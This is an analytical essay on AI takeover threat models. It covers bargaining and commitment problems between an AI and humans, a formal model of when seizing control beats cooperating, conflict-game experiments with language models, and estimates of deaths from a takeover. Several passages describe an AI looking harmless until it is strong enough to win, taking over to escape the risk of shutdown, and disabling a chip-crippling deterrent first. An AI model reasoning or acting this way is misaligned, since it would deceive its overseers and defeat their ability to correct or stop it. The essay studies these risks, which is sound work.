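The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose war would still bring losses of 0.1 to the AI and 0.2 to humans, but the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9 while humans put the AI's chance at 0.4. The AI then expects 0.8 from war and humans expect 0.4. Neither would accept less than that in a deal, so together they want at least 1.2, and there is only 1 to divide. Sharing information would help, but it can be dangerous. An AI that proved it could break into the electricity grid would also show engineers which flaw to fix. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can simply believe what the other says.

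Even if the two sides agree on the odds, they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but at least one can't be trusted to keep it later. Suppose the AI would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.9 chance next year, with the same losses from fighting as before. If humans attack now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If they wait, the AI can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it will accept nothing less, and humans will keep at most 0.2. Humans therefore have a strong reason to attack this year.

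The AI would want to prevent this by promising to take only 0.4 for ever, because war this year would give it just 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Humans would also do better under that deal, keeping 0.6 instead of the 0.5 they could expect from fighting. But next year the AI could demand 0.8, and unless something will stop it, humans have no reason to believe the promise. Scholars have explained the First World War and the ancient war between Athens and Sparta partly in this way, as attempts to defeat a rising power before it became too strong.

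The AI, by contrast, has a reason to wait. It would gain 0.2 by fighting this year and 0.8 by fighting next year, so it should keep the peace and try to look harmless until then. It might act sooner if it expected humans to attack, or if a rival superintelligence was about to appear.

Both sides would benefit from anything that made the AI's promise believable. The AI could accept limits on its growth that people could check or, as in the analysis by Miller and colleagues, verifiably change its goals. Humans could also keep some means of hurting it. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Ordinary life depends much less on those chips than an AI does, so carrying out this threat would harm people less than carrying out most others. But it would deter only an AI that couldn't find and disable the system first.

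### When a takeover would pay

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI that doesn't care about people should seize control. In each period that the AI operates, it gains 1. It multiplies the value of each later period by a discount factor *d*, so a *d* close to 1 means that it is patient. While it cooperates, there is a probability *s* in each period that humans will switch it off for good. A takeover costs *C* and uses up the first period, but always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown. The two policies are then worth:

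- **Cooperating:** 1 ÷ (1 − *d*(1 − *s*))
- **Taking over:** *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) − *C*

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Value of a takeover that costs nothing | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

The patient AI in the first row would give up nearly 49 periods' worth of gains to avoid a 1% risk. The impatient AI in the last row wouldn't take over even if the takeover itself used no resources, because it would lose more in the first period than it expects to gain later.

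Saklakov then adds humans who know the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, the humans shut it down first, or both sides attack. Peace can last only if attacking would leave the AI worse off, either because it cares about people or because it would lose too much in a takeover. Humans also have to know this, and Saklakov warns that checking a complex AI's incentives could take an impractical amount of computation.

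The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that takeovers always succeed. Suppose an attempt lowers the AI's payoff by 1 and a failed one leaves it with nothing. The patient AI in the first row would then need about a 52% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. In the model, the AI also has nothing to gain by waiting, whereas a real AI might expect to become stronger.

The chance of shutdown also matters a great deal, and people partly control it. If the AI in the first row would lose 10 in a takeover, it can expect 89 from taking over and only about 50 from cooperating. If people cut the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period, cooperating is worth about 91, so the AI prefers it. People could therefore make the AI peaceful by threatening it less, but they would also be less likely to stop it if they had misjudged its losses from a takeover or the AI's other motives.

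### Conflict games between language models

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models play a game with the same order of payoffs as Salib and Goldstein's. The best result was to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, then being the only one not to attack. In each round, the players chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. Otherwise it ended after ten rounds, but in most versions the players didn't know how long it would last. Four models played 20 games of each version, which makes 320 games in total:

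| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send each other public messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars broke out in the first round. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking would at least protect it from the worst result. Anthropic's Sonnet chose to do nothing, both to signal cooperation and to see whether peace would last.

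Messages reduced the number of wars in which both players attacked from 27 to 7. One-sided attacks hardly changed, going from 25 to 27. Talking may have reassured players who would have attacked out of fear without restraining those who wanted the best payoff.

When players knew that the game had ten rounds, they could reason backwards from the last one. In round ten, a player has no future cooperation to lose by attacking. If both will attack then, neither has any cooperation to protect in round nine, and the same reasoning leads back to the first round. Three quarters of these games did end in the first round. Peace through trade has the same problem, because it also depends on neither side knowing which trade will be the last. An AI that could predict when machines would replace its last human worker would know roughly when that trade would come.

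The models behaved very differently with identical payoffs. Over all four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 85% for Google's Gemini, 75% for GPT-5 Mini and 32.5% for Sonnet. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but its games always ended in an attack when it was told there were ten rounds. Nothing real was at stake, and the models were presumably trained on many textbook accounts of such games, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an AI would treat humanity. They do show that capable systems can make opposite choices under the same incentives.

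In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar differences in more realistic situations. They gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios, such as one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. In 39% of cases, the models failed to choose the action that was best for everyone. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2% of the time.

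In stag hunts, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated only 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 31% of the time, compared with 59% in prisoner's dilemmas. A selfish player would do the opposite, never cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma but cooperating in a stag hunt if it trusted the other side. These two models evidently weren't just calculating what was best for themselves.

### Harm from an AI that fears nobody

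A sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to attack out of fear, but it might still kill people as a side effect of something else. Builders digging the foundations of a house destroy ants' nests without seeing the ants as a threat. Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would do something similar on a much larger scale.

Plants, animals and people all contain energy, and an indifferent AI would use it if collecting it took less energy than it yielded. People often reply that the AI could leave us alone and go to space, which has far more energy than the Earth. Soares answers that it could use both. It might also surround the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its light, which would freeze the Earth even if the AI never attacked anyone.

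The amounts at stake on Earth are tiny by comparison. All the energy in living things is less than the Sun gives out in a ten-thousandth of a second. But Clip would kill everyone if doing so produced even one extra paperclip overall. An AI that feared nobody would therefore spare people only if they were useful to it, or if it cared about them at least a little.

### Whether people would be worth trading with

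Salib and Goldstein argue that a superintelligence could still have a use for human workers even if it could do every job better, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. An accountant takes a full hour and charges $300, so the lawyer saves $200 by hiring him, even though she is better at taxes.

Suppose Clip is short of computer chips, and each hour of a chip's time is worth 1,000 paperclips. Repairing its servers would take one of those hours. People could do the repairs without using the chip, and the food and electricity needed to keep them alive until they finished would be worth 200 paperclips. Clip would gain 800 paperclips by hiring them, even if they work much more slowly than it would. If Clip became cleverer and could make 5,000 paperclips with an hour of a chip's time, it would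 gain more by hiring them.

Now suppose that Clip is short of electricity instead, and that the electricity people use during the job could make 6,000 paperclips. Clip would do the repairs itself and take their electricity. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have a strong incentive to let humans "starve in the dark". They hope that a more powerful AI would have fewer such shortages, perhaps because it would build fusion reactors. But an AI with a goal as open-ended as Clip's could use that energy too.

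Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading what they have, but not that the weaker one will earn enough to live on or that the stronger one will let it keep what it has. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. Horses could still pull carts, but in most places the work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. He adds that a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and turn the material into something more useful to it than people.

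Trade gives an AI a much better reason for peace while it still needs people than after it has built replacements for them. Engines have replaced horses for most work, and many of the horses that remain are alive because people like them.

### The small cost of sparing people

Even a very slight liking for people would be enough for an AI to spare them, because it would give up so little by doing so. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could let that much through, capture the rest and lose almost nothing. Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The AI might also have to develop more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, but he guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

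Soares doesn't really dispute this arithmetic. His argument is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and he thinks an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little unless we manage to make it care. A language model may have picked up some concern for people from human writing, and keeping even a little of it could be enough.

However, an AI's slight concern for people would be enough to save them only if no other slight preference about the Earth outweighed it. The online comment *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* lists some preferences that could compete with sparing people, such as making the planet beautiful, saving its ecosystems or filling it with intelligent life. An AI might pursue any of these in a way that killed everyone. To spare people, it would then have to give up using the whole Earth for something else it slightly preferred, rather than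 just one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

### How many people might die

In the discussion of Soares's essay, Christiano estimated that if an AI with the wrong goals took over, there would be around a 50% chance of billions of people dying. He was arguing against figures like 99%, but he also thought Soares had explained poorly why the chance was more like 50% than 1%.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later gave a 40% chance that such a takeover would kill more than half of all people, and a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%. These figures imply that, on average, between about 30% and 70% of people would die. He thinks AIs may be slightly kind, or may spare people as part of a trade, but says it would be insane to rely on this. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he likewise expects large fractions of people to die but thinks literal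 extinction is unlikely.

Another writer, who compared their estimate with Greenblatt's, expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. They doubt that an AI with the wrong goals would calmly work out how little it takes to keep people alive, and suspect that many such AIs would be erratic enough to kill people even if doing so greatly harmed their own interests. But the writer also gives a 63% chance that superintelligence will kill less than 1% of the population, mainly because they think a takeover may well not happen.

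All of these numbers are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and Greenblatt calls his own extremely rough. He doesn't think moderate disagreements about them should change what people do now. Even if a takeover would kill 25% of people on average rather than 90%, about two billion people would die.
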